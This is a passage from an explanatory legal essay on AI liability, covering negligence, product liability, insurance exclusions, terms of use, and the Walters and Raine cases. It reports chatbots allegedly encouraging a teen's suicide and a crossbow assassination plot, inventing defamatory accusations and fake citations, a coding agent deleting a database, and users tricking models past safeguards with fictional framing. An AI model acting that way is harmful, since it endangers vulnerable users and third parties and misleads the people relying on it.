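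They argue that part of this needs no new law. In 1932, a court held a tugboat's owners liable for lacking a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Courts can likewise find an AI developer negligent even when it follows industry practice. Kierans and colleagues think a voluntary standard, such as NIST's risk management framework, could help a court decide what was reasonable, but Trout and colleagues expect that certification will almost never decide a negligence case on its own.

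Better records would help courts, regulators and insurers, but they would not solve the problem of developers that cannot pay. Victims of a developer that took every reasonable precaution would also still get nothing under negligence law. Records can also discourage candor, because a plaintiff's lawyer may later read them to a jury. Trout and colleagues want governments to adjust the rules on disclosure in lawsuits so that companies have less reason to hide what they learn from accidents.

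Another nuclear liability rule fills a gap in the insurance proposals. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear plant operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if poor security made it possible. Under a similar rule, a developer that protected its model's weights poorly would be liable for harm caused by thieves who used them.

### Caps, missing data and careless customers

Critics of Price-Anderson have long complained that a cap subsidizes risk, because the public bears any losses above it. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps liability at a much lower level. This is convincing for the $10 billion developer but less so for Google, whose parent company is worth far more than $200 billion and would owe less under Trout's cap than under ordinary tort law. Trout's claim that a higher cap would not increase safety spending is a conjecture, and if it is wrong, the largest companies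 would benefit most.

Government support can add another subsidy. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that this program has made its beneficiaries less careful. Charging for support encourages care only if the price rises with the risk. The nuclear program once set its indemnity fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so running a plant more safely did not lower the operator's fee.

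Insurers lack the data to price AI risk more accurately. Nuclear insurers charge an average of about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor, after decades of inspections and few claims. AI developers have no comparable record, and their models change so fast that last year's losses may be a poor guide to next year's. Trout answers that insurers can do what they did for reactors and study how an accident might happen instead of counting past ones. But engineers understand the physics of a reactor much better than anyone understands a frontier model.

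Trout suggests a compulsory government program for risks beyond the private market, which would charge developers a fee for each large training run. Officials would base the fee on a survey of experts, including people at the developers. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays the most for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. Each respondent does best by answering honestly if most of the others do. Developers would still want to understate the danger to lower their own fees, so officials could ignore a company's answers when calculating that company's fee. The method rewards experts for reporting what they believe, so it doesn't protect against mistakes they share. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

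Another problem with exclusive liability is that it may shield other careless parties. If victims could sue only the developer, a power company would have less reason to keep a manual override when it gives an AI agent control of its network. Trout and colleagues explain that the developer could normally still recover money from others who were at fault. This would restore some of the incentive to be careful, if the developer had the evidence and was willing to sue a customer.

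The nuclear precedent also fits AI only partly, because Price-Anderson puts the burden of liability on the company that runs the reactor, not the one that designed it. A developer that runs its model on its own computers resembles the plant operator, but one that publishes the weights is more like the reactor designer. Making that developer exclusively liable would shield the people who control the model from liability.

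### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

While scholars debated compulsory insurance, many insurers were trying to avoid AI risks. Older business policies often don't mention AI and may therefore cover it by accident, which insurers call silent coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms and is part of the data company Verisk, responded with three optional exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026.

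Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the American association of independent insurance agents, describes three forms. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for the last of these, and a third applies to separate policies for products and completed work. All three define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. The operative text of Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the narrower form, is one sentence excluding injury "arising out of" such a system. A restaurant with the broad form might have no cover if its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about allergens.

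Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* lists similar optional exclusions among its 2026 plans for farm policies and for the businessowners policies that small firms commonly buy. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. It applies to policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. In London, the lawyer Jonathan Hopkins put absolute exclusions on the agenda of a Lloyd's Market Association forum in April 2026 (Hopkins 2026, *AI and Policy Wordings*, slides).

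It is unclear how many policies now contain these terms. Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of the AI exclusion forms that insurers filed, but insurers do not necessarily use the forms once they are approved. A founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover and so had an interest in the answer, predicted that 95 percent of insurers would adopt Verisk's exclusions immediately. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions, still did not know the number. Lam defended exclusions by saying that without them insurers might refuse some customers altogether. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional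 liability policies.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI, with limits of up to $50 million, a tenth of the first layer of insurance for a single nuclear site. Testudo's policies are for companies that use generative AI, and the firm said before its launch that it would not yet insure developers, because existing technology policies covered them.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions, relying mainly on public descriptions, which may suggest broader coverage than the contracts provide. It found insurers willing to cover false answers, copyright claims and some failures of autonomous agents, but none that publicly offered to cover the combined losses of many customers when one underlying model fails. Insurance depends on customers not all having accidents at once, but a defect in one widely used model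 could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Trout and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80 percent of the market for models that businesses reach through an API.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such failures from ordinary policies for now and eventually cover them through a dedicated pool. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that exclusions alone will discourage businesses from using AI, and proposes government measures to build an insurance market. After September 11, insurers withdrew terrorism cover so abruptly that airlines and builders could not meet the insurance conditions in their loans, and Congress had to arrange support quickly. Trout and colleagues want governments to negotiate any AI backstop before a disaster, while they can still demand premiums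 and security measures in return.

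## What a victim must prove under each classification

Insurance pools and government backstops are meant for enormous losses, so someone hurt in a smaller accident has to win an ordinary lawsuit. Her lawyers rarely rely on a single classification. Adam Raine's parents, for example, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Watwe (2025) reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. A jury would hear much the same evidence on each claim but would have to answer different questions about it.

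### Duty and breach

A negligence plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. Duty is usually easy to prove when someone is physically hurt. Lawfare explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger.

The duty of care is much narrower for financial loss and emotional distress. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan imagines a carelessly built sales agent that defrauds a customer and a chatbot that causes a child severe distress through sexualized conversation. Existing negligence law would probably give neither victim a claim against the developer. Classifying the model as a product might help the child, but the customer would still struggle because product liability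 traditionally covers injury to people and property. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize a new duty to take care not to release a model that does things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

On breach, California judges tell jurors to decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the defendant's situation. The best-known attempt to make that more precise comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), about a barge that broke loose and sank with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if

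B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a danger without removing it, so the modern version of Hand's test compares the cost of a precaution with the reduction in the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differed somewhat from the one economists now use. California's instruction contains no formula, but lawyers make the same argument in words when they say a company could have prevented an accident cheaply.

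*Operational Agency* (2026) counts an AI developer's content filters, human oversight and limits on launching other agents as part of B, the burden of taking precautions in the Hand formula for negligence. It also treats a failure to do adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, as evidence of breach.

### Two tests for a defective design

A product plaintiff must also prove causation and damage, but she has to show a defect in the product instead of carelessness by the seller. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. According to Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, the Raines rely on this test. It suits blatant failures, because jurors can tell without expert testimony that a homework helper should not encourage suicide. It is less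 useful for technical risks, such as a coding agent deleting a database, because few people know how often to expect them.

The more common test, risk-utility, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks. Under the third Restatement, the plaintiff must show that such an alternative existed. In California, by contrast, once a plaintiff proves that the design was a substantial factor in her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors weigh the gravity and likelihood of the harm against the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design. If they can't decide, the company loses, which matters for the coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco.

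### One accident under three rules

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that controls floodgates. The agent has a 2 percent chance each year of failing and flooding a town. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5 percent.

If a flood would cost $4 billion, the safeguard saves an average of $60 million a year (1.5 percent of $4 billion), which is three times its cost. Leaving it out is therefore negligent. It is also a design defect under the risk-utility test, because the agent with the safeguard is a reasonable alternative design.

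If a flood would cost $1 billion, the safeguard saves only $15 million a year, so a careful developer could leave it out. The flooded residents would lose under both negligence and the risk-utility test. True strict liability would make the developer pay, because it ignores the cost of precautions. A jury might also hold the developer liable under the consumer expectations test if it thought people expect floodgates to work.

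Strict liability would not make the developer add the safeguard in the $1 billion case. The safeguard would cut expected damages from $20 million to $5 million a year, but its own cost would bring the total to $25 million. The developer would instead compensate the town when a flood came. It might also raise its price or stop selling the agent for floodgates.

The calculation is reliable only if its inputs are. If the safeguard also makes the agent refuse some legitimate commands, at a cost to customers of $50 million a year, the full burden is $70 million, and leaving the safeguard out is reasonable even in the $4 billion case. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because a negligence analysis can include benefits like these, including benefits to people who never pay the developer. Strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm without crediting it for those wider benefits, so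 the developer might withhold a useful function, such as finding security flaws.

The developer might also supply its system to consumers, professionals or the military. The table gives the usual American position, though state laws differ.

| | Consumer product | Professional service | System built to military specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can sue** | Buyers, users and injured bystanders | Mainly the client or patient; outsiders in limited cases | Injured civilians and service members, with extra obstacles when the injury arises from military operations |
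| **What they prove** | A defect, causation, and injury to a person or property | Work below the standard of a competent professional, causation, and a loss that may be purely financial | A defect or negligence, causation and injury, and often that the developer departed from the specification |
| **Main defenses** | No reasonable safer design; misuse; the victim's own fault | The work was competent; no duty to this person; the client's own fault | The government contractor defense, as well as the ordinary ones |
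| **Who pays** | The developer, and sometimes other sellers | The professional or an insurer; the developer if it is separately liable | The developer if the defense fails; otherwise the victim bears any loss that government benefits don't cover |

A professional who uses an AI tool is usually easier to sue than the tool's developer. In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) expect a "reasonably prudent attorney" to know that a chatbot may invent cases and to check its citations. A client who loses a case over fake citations can therefore sue the lawyer for malpractice without proving anything about the chatbot's design.

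### How strict liability drifted toward negligence

Negligence and the risk-utility test led to the same results for the floodgates because they weigh nearly the same factors. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how the rules for design and warning defects drifted back toward negligence after courts had adopted strict product liability.

Strict liability was always easier to apply to manufacturing defects than to design defects. A jury can compare an exploding bottle with the maker's other bottles, but to judge a design it must compare it with an alternative design and weigh the costs and benefits. The Third Restatement adopted this risk-utility test for design defects in 1998. People still overlook this change. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* opens by correcting the previous essay, which had described liability for design defects as strict.

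Both sides in the AI litigation therefore tend to exaggerate the effect of classifying AI as a product. The classification usually adds little legal risk for a developer with a well-chosen design and does little to help a family that has no evidence of a safer design.

Some strict liability remains. A plaintiff could try to present a rare bad answer as a manufacturing defect, arguing that it departed from the developer's published rules for the model, much as a defective bottle departs from its design. The weakness is that the model itself is exactly what the developer released. Dickinson, who generally opposes new laws for AI, still considers true strict liability a viable option when nobody can trace a system's failure to a particular mistake.

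### What the product label still changes

A plaintiff can bring a product claim against any business in the chain of distribution, including a careful retailer. A company that resells a chatbot under its own name might therefore have to pay for a defect it could not have found. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff would have to show that the reseller itself had been careless.

Classifying AI as a product also gives no product liability claim to people hurt by a system that the developer never sold or otherwise distributed commercially. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that uses an unreleased model as its own sales agent on message boards. The agent endorses a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The brother has no product claim, but he can sue for negligence. People also have no product claim if they are harmed by a thief who steals a poorly guarded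 model, or by a corrupt employee of an outside testing firm that received a private copy.

Negligence also better fits the accusation that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market, because it lets jurors examine the tests and the decision to release the model. Ramakrishnan also worries that product law focuses too much on consumers. A model that helps a hacker break into a hospital may work just as the hacker expects, so a test based on users' expectations would do little to help the patients.

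The classification can affect which evidence a jury hears. Watwe reports that on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published plans to refine how ChatGPT blocks content and to make emergency services easier to reach. Federal courts don't let a plaintiff use later safety improvements to prove negligence or a defect, though she may use them to show that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it. California's state courts also exclude them as proof of negligence, but the state's highest court allowed them in strict liability cases in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). Classifying ChatGPT as a product might therefore let jurors in San Francisco hear about changes OpenAI made after a death.

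### Variable answers and changing models

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, which complicates the requirement that harm be foreseeable. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that if neither the developer nor the user can foresee how a harm will occur, courts are deciding foreseeability after the fact. But courts generally ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact words that led to it. A developer that knows its chatbot sometimes reinforces delusions can foresee that a user may get hurt. Tech Justice Law Project makes this argument when it describes one user's death as a foreseeable result of releasing inadequately tested products at scale.

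Restrepo and colleagues want to establish foreseeability mathematically. They model one simplified attention head, a component that weighs earlier words when a language model chooses the next one, and calculate when it switches from sound legal reasoning to inventing cases. Their model is too simple to predict what a commercial chatbot will do. Courts have little need for it, because the danger is already obvious from the number of lawyers they have punished for citing invented cases.

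Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had defended a model's dangerous behavior as impossible to predict or prevent. In *Raine*, OpenAI instead says it tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health. A company that admitted releasing a system it knew it couldn't control would invite punitive damages. In the Florida shooting cases, OpenAI makes a different argument, that it could not have predicted what a user would do.

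Variation in a chatbot's answers also affects how a plaintiff proves a defect. A transcript shows what the chatbot told one person, but not how often it says such things. An expert could run the same conversation 10,000 times on the original system and 10,000 times with an extra filter. If the original gave a dangerous answer three times and the filtered version never did, the plaintiff would have an alternative design and an estimate of its benefit. At that rate, the original would give about 300 dangerous answers in a million such conversations.

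The expert would need the version of the system involved in the injury. Under California's instruction, jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible "at the time of manufacture", and a developer may have changed its chatbot the week before an injury. If the developer has retired the relevant version, the plaintiff needs a working copy. The chatbot's answer may also have depended on hidden instructions and on stored information about the user.

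Frequent updates can also help her find an alternative design. She could point to an earlier version, a competitor's model, or a safeguard that the developer already uses for another subject. The developer would probably reply that the safer version refuses too many harmless requests, and the jury would have to weigh that drawback too.

A plaintiff may have trouble finding an expert willing to testify. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the independent testing groups, which also depend on those developers for access to models. Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction" rule for negligence. If a chatbot encouraged a user to kill himself, for example, the plaintiff could take her case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless, though the jury could still decide for the developer. Many states already have a similar rule in product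 law, so adopting this one would remove another advantage of classifying AI as a product. The rule would help less in cases like a bad medication schedule, where people may disagree about whether the system malfunctioned.

### Proving causation

A negligence plaintiff must show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused her injury. Weil, a law professor, thinks this requirement will defeat many claims against AI developers. If a developer skipped a safety test, for example, the plaintiff must prove that the test would have led the developer to fix or withhold the model, which is hard when nobody fully understands how the model works.

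The floodgates example shows how the problem arises. The $20 million safeguard would prevent three out of four failures, so it would probably have prevented any particular flood. If the best available safeguard cost the same but cut the yearly chance of failure only from 2 percent to 1.2 percent, omitting it would still be negligent, because with a $4 billion loss at stake it would save an expected $32 million a year. But it would prevent only two out of five failures, so the residents could not show that it would probably have prevented their flood. On a strict reading of the rule, the developer would never have to pay damages for omitting it.

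Courts often relax the rule in such cases. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (4th Cir. 1962), a captain did not go back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. Nobody could say whether a search would have saved him, but the court still awarded full damages. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (2d Cir. 1998), the court reasoned that if conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the conduct caused it. Ramakrishnan cites both cases and concludes that strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weak evidence of causation. That gives plaintiffs a reason to prove carelessness even when they have a product claim.

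None of this helps a plaintiff who can't show which model was involved. *Acting with AI* proposes using the log of a user's interactions as the main evidence for dividing fault. A developer that runs its own model can keep such logs, but one that publishes the weights usually has no record of how others use them. A hospital hit by a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that this lack of traceability rewards developers for choosing the riskier form of release. Under negligence law, a court can at least count that choice against them.

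### Suicide, crime and evaded safeguards

Someone other than the developer often commits the last act before the injury. With some exceptions, courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent choice that broke the chain of causation, but many now ask whether it was foreseeable. In California, the plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the death, but not that it was the only cause.

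In *Raine*, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that the chatbot told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back several years. His parents allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods and offered to help write a note. These claims and allegations could all be true. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts support the argument that he might have died anyway, but they would not excuse a design that made a vulnerable user's death more likely, particularly if he had told the chatbot about them.

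A third party's crime does not automatically excuse a developer. Under the second Restatement, a criminal act does not protect a defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court held that an organization holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. The case is a good precedent for victims of a stolen model that can help design weapons, but a weaker one for the Florida State University plaintiffs, because a chatbot that can provide a building's busy hours is much less dangerous than anthrax.

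A chatbot can also contribute to a crime by encouraging it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow in 2021. When he told his AI companion about the plan, it replied, "That's very wise." Krook reports that the English judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. The judge was sentencing Chail and did not rule on the developer's liability, but the case shows that a court can hold a person responsible for a crime while finding that a chatbot influenced him.

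Some users deliberately trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Krook accepts that this may break the chain of causation but would limit the defense to sophisticated attempts. That limit seems sensible because, if pretending to write a novel is enough to get dangerous instructions, the developer should expect people to try it. A new attack that took experts months to devise is much harder to foresee. But the distinction may not last, because anyone can copy a sophisticated attack once someone publishes it.

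### How mock jurors divide the blame

Jurors who decide that several parties caused an injury usually divide the fault by percentage. An AI system can't be a defendant, but jurors may blame it anyway. In November 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu et al.) tested what happens to that blame. Its 199 American participants, recruited online, each received two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

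Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system, and the system. Of the 190 who passed a reading check on both cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

One participant had assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. In the second round, the participant assigned 25 percent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. A victim with a $100,000 loss could then recover at most $75,000, compared with $90,000 if the company had taken over the system's share.

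When participants divided the blame again without the AI system, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed it. Many of these participants had just scaled up everyone's percentage, as courts often do when one wrongdoer cannot pay. After allowing for that, the victim or user still received extra blame in 26 of 95 answers (27 percent). This smaller figure is better evidence that people shift blame away from the company. But the study can't rule out that some participants simply changed their minds, because it had no comparison group that divided the blame twice with the AI system included both times.

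A third round tested whether people would adjust their findings to get the result they preferred. Most participants learned of a legal rule with a sharp cutoff, such as one that denies compensation to a victim who is at least 50 percent at fault. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a cutoff, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had not heard of one. One participant made what they called "a small adjustment", reducing the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, which restored the victim's right to compensation.

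All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree and experience with online studies. They read short descriptions alone, without hearing lawyers or witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. The study used only a simplified negligence test, so it doesn't show whether jurors would decide differently if a judge called the system a product. It does give plaintiffs' lawyers a reason to talk about the company's design choices instead of what "the AI" did.

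Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that carelessly deploy or use generative AI. A victim could then collect everything she is owed from any one of them, which would help when jurors blame a user who has no money, but not when they blame the victim herself. In 23 of the 97 answers, some of the AI system's share was moved to the victim alone.

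## What disclaimers and terms of use can do

If a jury finds the user partly at fault for an accident, the company pays less. Developers also try to shift responsibility to users before any accident happens, through the terms people accept when they sign up. How much these terms protect a developer depends on the clause, the kind of harm, and whether the injured person agreed to them.

### Warnings, warranties, caps and bans

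OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since January 1, contain several kinds of protection that lawyers and journalists often lump together as "disclaimers". One is a warning that output "may not always be accurate" and that users should not treat it as a substitute for professional advice. A warning is supposed to change what people do. A user who checks an answer may avoid the harm, and if she doesn't check it, OpenAI can argue that she was partly at fault.

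OpenAI also disclaims any warranty by providing its services "as is". This removes promises about quality that the law might otherwise read into a sale, but it doesn't warn users of any danger.

Other clauses limit how much a user can recover and where she can seek it. OpenAI caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or the fees the user paid in the previous twelve months, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. Users also agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually and give up a jury trial. They can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, though probably few do.

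Finally, OpenAI bans certain uses, including "any illegal, harmful, or abusive activity" and attempts to get around its safeguards. These bans let the company close an account and, after an accident, argue that the user broke the rules.

Anthropic's consumer terms, as of October 2025, also provided Claude "as is" and banned harmful uses. They capped liability at six months of fees instead of twelve, again with a minimum of $100, and sent disputes to San Francisco courts instead of arbitration.

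### What a seller cannot disclaim

American law makes it easy for sellers to disclaim warranties. Nearly every state has adopted the sales rules of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute. Section 2-316 lets a seller exclude implied warranties if the wording is clear and, in a written contract, conspicuous, which is why companies print these clauses in capitals.

The code is stricter about limits on damages. Under section 2-719, a clause that limits consequential damages for personal injury from consumer goods is "prima facie unconscionable", so a court presumes it is too unfair to enforce. This presumption does not cover limits on damages for commercial losses.

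These sections govern claims for breach of contract. An injured person can also bring a product liability claim in tort, where the terms protect the seller even less. Under section 18 of the third Restatement, disclaimers and waivers do not defeat or reduce an otherwise valid claim for an injury caused by a new product. The rule grew out of cases such as *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960). Claus Henningsen had bought a new Plymouth, and his wife was hurt when the steering failed ten days after delivery. The fine print limited the manufacturer's responsibility to replacing defective parts. New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce this limit, partly because the major carmakers all used the same form and buyers, like ChatGPT's users now, had no chance to bargain over the terms.

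If a court classifies ChatGPT as a product, the $100 cap will therefore give OpenAI almost no protection against a claim over a death. OpenAI acknowledges in its terms that some states do not allow such limits, and that "some or all of the terms above may not apply to you".

A warning can still help the seller in a product case because it bears on whether the product was defective. But it does not excuse every dangerous design. Under the commentary to the third Restatement, sellers should choose a safer design over a warning if they can reasonably remove the danger.

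An arbitration clause may also be enforceable when a cap is not. In theory, it sends the claim to a different decision-maker without reducing its value, and federal law generally requires courts to enforce such agreements. But arbitration is mostly private and creates no binding precedent, which weakens Sharkey's argument that lawsuits uncover hazards regulators have missed.

The arbitration clause does not always apply, because minors can usually cancel their contracts and companies outside the agreement may not be able to use it. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration. That ruling does not settle whether OpenAI could force its own users to arbitrate an injury claim.

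### Services and business customers

If ChatGPT is a service, the Uniform Commercial Code's sales rules and section 18 do not directly apply, so the user loses both the implied warranties and the presumption against limits on damages for personal injury. Courts would instead apply state law on releases, agreements in which people give up the right to sue for negligence.

Courts often enforce a release signed by someone joining a gym or going skydiving, but they are much less willing to do so when people need the service. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's highest court invalidated a release that a hospital had made a patient sign before admitting him. The court reasoned that the hospital provided an essential service to the public and that a patient in need of care could not bargain. A chatbot falls somewhere between a gym and a hospital. Nobody has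 to use one, but more than 300 million people a week ask OpenAI's chatbot about their health, according to a company figure cited in the newsletter scenarica (2026).

The wording may matter too, because California courts expect a release of liability for negligence to be clear. OpenAI caps its liability "under these Terms", and an injured user could argue that this covers only breaches of the contract. OpenAI would answer that the same section excludes several kinds of damages without those words. Even a clear release would not protect OpenAI from a claim of gross negligence in California.

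Business customers have the least protection against these clauses. Product liability in tort generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a business usually has to rely on its contract. Courts also expect businesses to protect their own interests. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary, OpenAI requires business customers to arbitrate and caps their recovery at the previous twelve months' fees. If a company paying $60,000 a year for a coding agent lost $5 million because the agent deleted its customer database, it could recover at most 1.2 percent of its loss under that cap.

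A business that accepts OpenAI's Terms of Use must indemnify the company, which means covering OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over the business's use of the system. OpenAI may owe business customers indemnities of its own, but its *Service Terms* exclude beta features from them. A business that tries an agent in beta therefore takes on more of the risk at the stage when the agent is least tested.

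### Walters v. OpenAI

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's warnings came in a defamation case. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately. When he gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint, it replied that it could not access the internet. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that Riehl already had a copy of the complaint and established within an hour and a half that the accusation was false.

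OpenAI's motion to dismiss, available through Law360, describes the warnings Riehl had received. A line below the text box stated that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Another warning appeared at login, and the terms required users to verify text before publishing it.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. Judge Tracie Cason of a state trial court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for the company on May 19, 2025, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025). She granted summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial but, unlike a dismissal at the start of a case, based on the evidence.

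Cason held first that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. The warnings supported this conclusion, as did ChatGPT's reply that it couldn't open the link, the fact that its training data ended before the lawsuit began, and Riehl's own knowledge of the case. Riehl himself had not believed the accusation.

She also found no evidence of negligence. Walters had not shown what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and had not rebutted an expert who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to invent facts. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, since a developer would have to pay for every mistake however careful it had been. Walters also failed to prove "actual malice", which he had to do because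 he was a public figure. This required showing that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it was probably false.

The last ground was damages. Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for any actual loss. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The warnings therefore contributed to the rulings on meaning and fault, but not to the ruling on damages, which was enough by itself to defeat the claim. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman says the case was so weak that he thinks it offers only limited lessons. He adds that defamation suits over chatbots would be pointless if such disclaimers were always sufficient. He also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice, because a company that large more or less sets the standard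 it has to meet.

A job applicant would have a stronger claim if an employer rejected them after ChatGPT invented a criminal conviction. The employer would have no court file to check the answer against, and the applicant would have lost a job. OpenAI could reply that its terms forbid using output about a person to make employment decisions. But the applicant might never have agreed to those terms, and a court might decide that a reasonable employer would believe a detailed accusation despite a general warning below the text box.

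### The terms-of-use defense in Raine

OpenAI made a more ambitious argument in its November 2025 answer to the suit over Adam Raine's death, blaming the death at least partly on his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, TechSpot reports. PC Gamer reports that the company relied on usage policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. It also cited the clause in which users promise not to rely on output as their only source of truth.

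The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He objected that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its rules "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025).

The most important word in OpenAI's list is "unforeseeable". A manufacturer generally does not have to design for a use nobody could expect, but it must consider misuse it can foresee. A ban is poor evidence that a use was unforeseeable, because companies usually ban things they expect people to try. A court applied similar reasoning to cars in *Larsen v. General Motors* (8th Cir. 1968), where a driver was hurt when a head-on crash pushed the steering column into his head. General Motors argued that it had no duty to design for collisions because nobody buys a car to crash it. The court held that collisions are foreseeable and that the company had to take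 reasonable care to limit the injuries.

The Raines can argue that OpenAI foresaw conversations about suicide and also detected Adam's. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm while he was using ChatGPT, but that OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted his parents. The complaint contrasts this with ChatGPT's automatic refusal of some requests for copyrighted material. If the allegations are true, OpenAI could both detect the banned use and interrupt it.

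OpenAI could answer that ending every conversation about suicide might isolate people who need help. This is a serious argument about design, and a jury could weigh it in OpenAI's favor. But it is hard to reconcile with a defense based on the ban, because it assumes that ChatGPT should sometimes keep talking to users who mention suicide.

The clause about relying on output is even less useful here. It concerns factual accuracy, whereas the Raines mainly complain that ChatGPT encouraged their son and helped him plan his death. A user who checks every fact in an answer can still be harmed by encouragement to carry out his plan.

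A breach of the terms might still reduce the damages. In California, jurors can assign a percentage of fault to the injured person even in a strict liability case. If they valued the family's loss at $10 million and found Adam 20 percent at fault, OpenAI would owe $8 million. The jurors would have to judge his conduct by what is expected of a 16-year-old. OpenAI's current terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but the Raines allege that the company did not check ages or ask for parental consent when a teenager subscribed.

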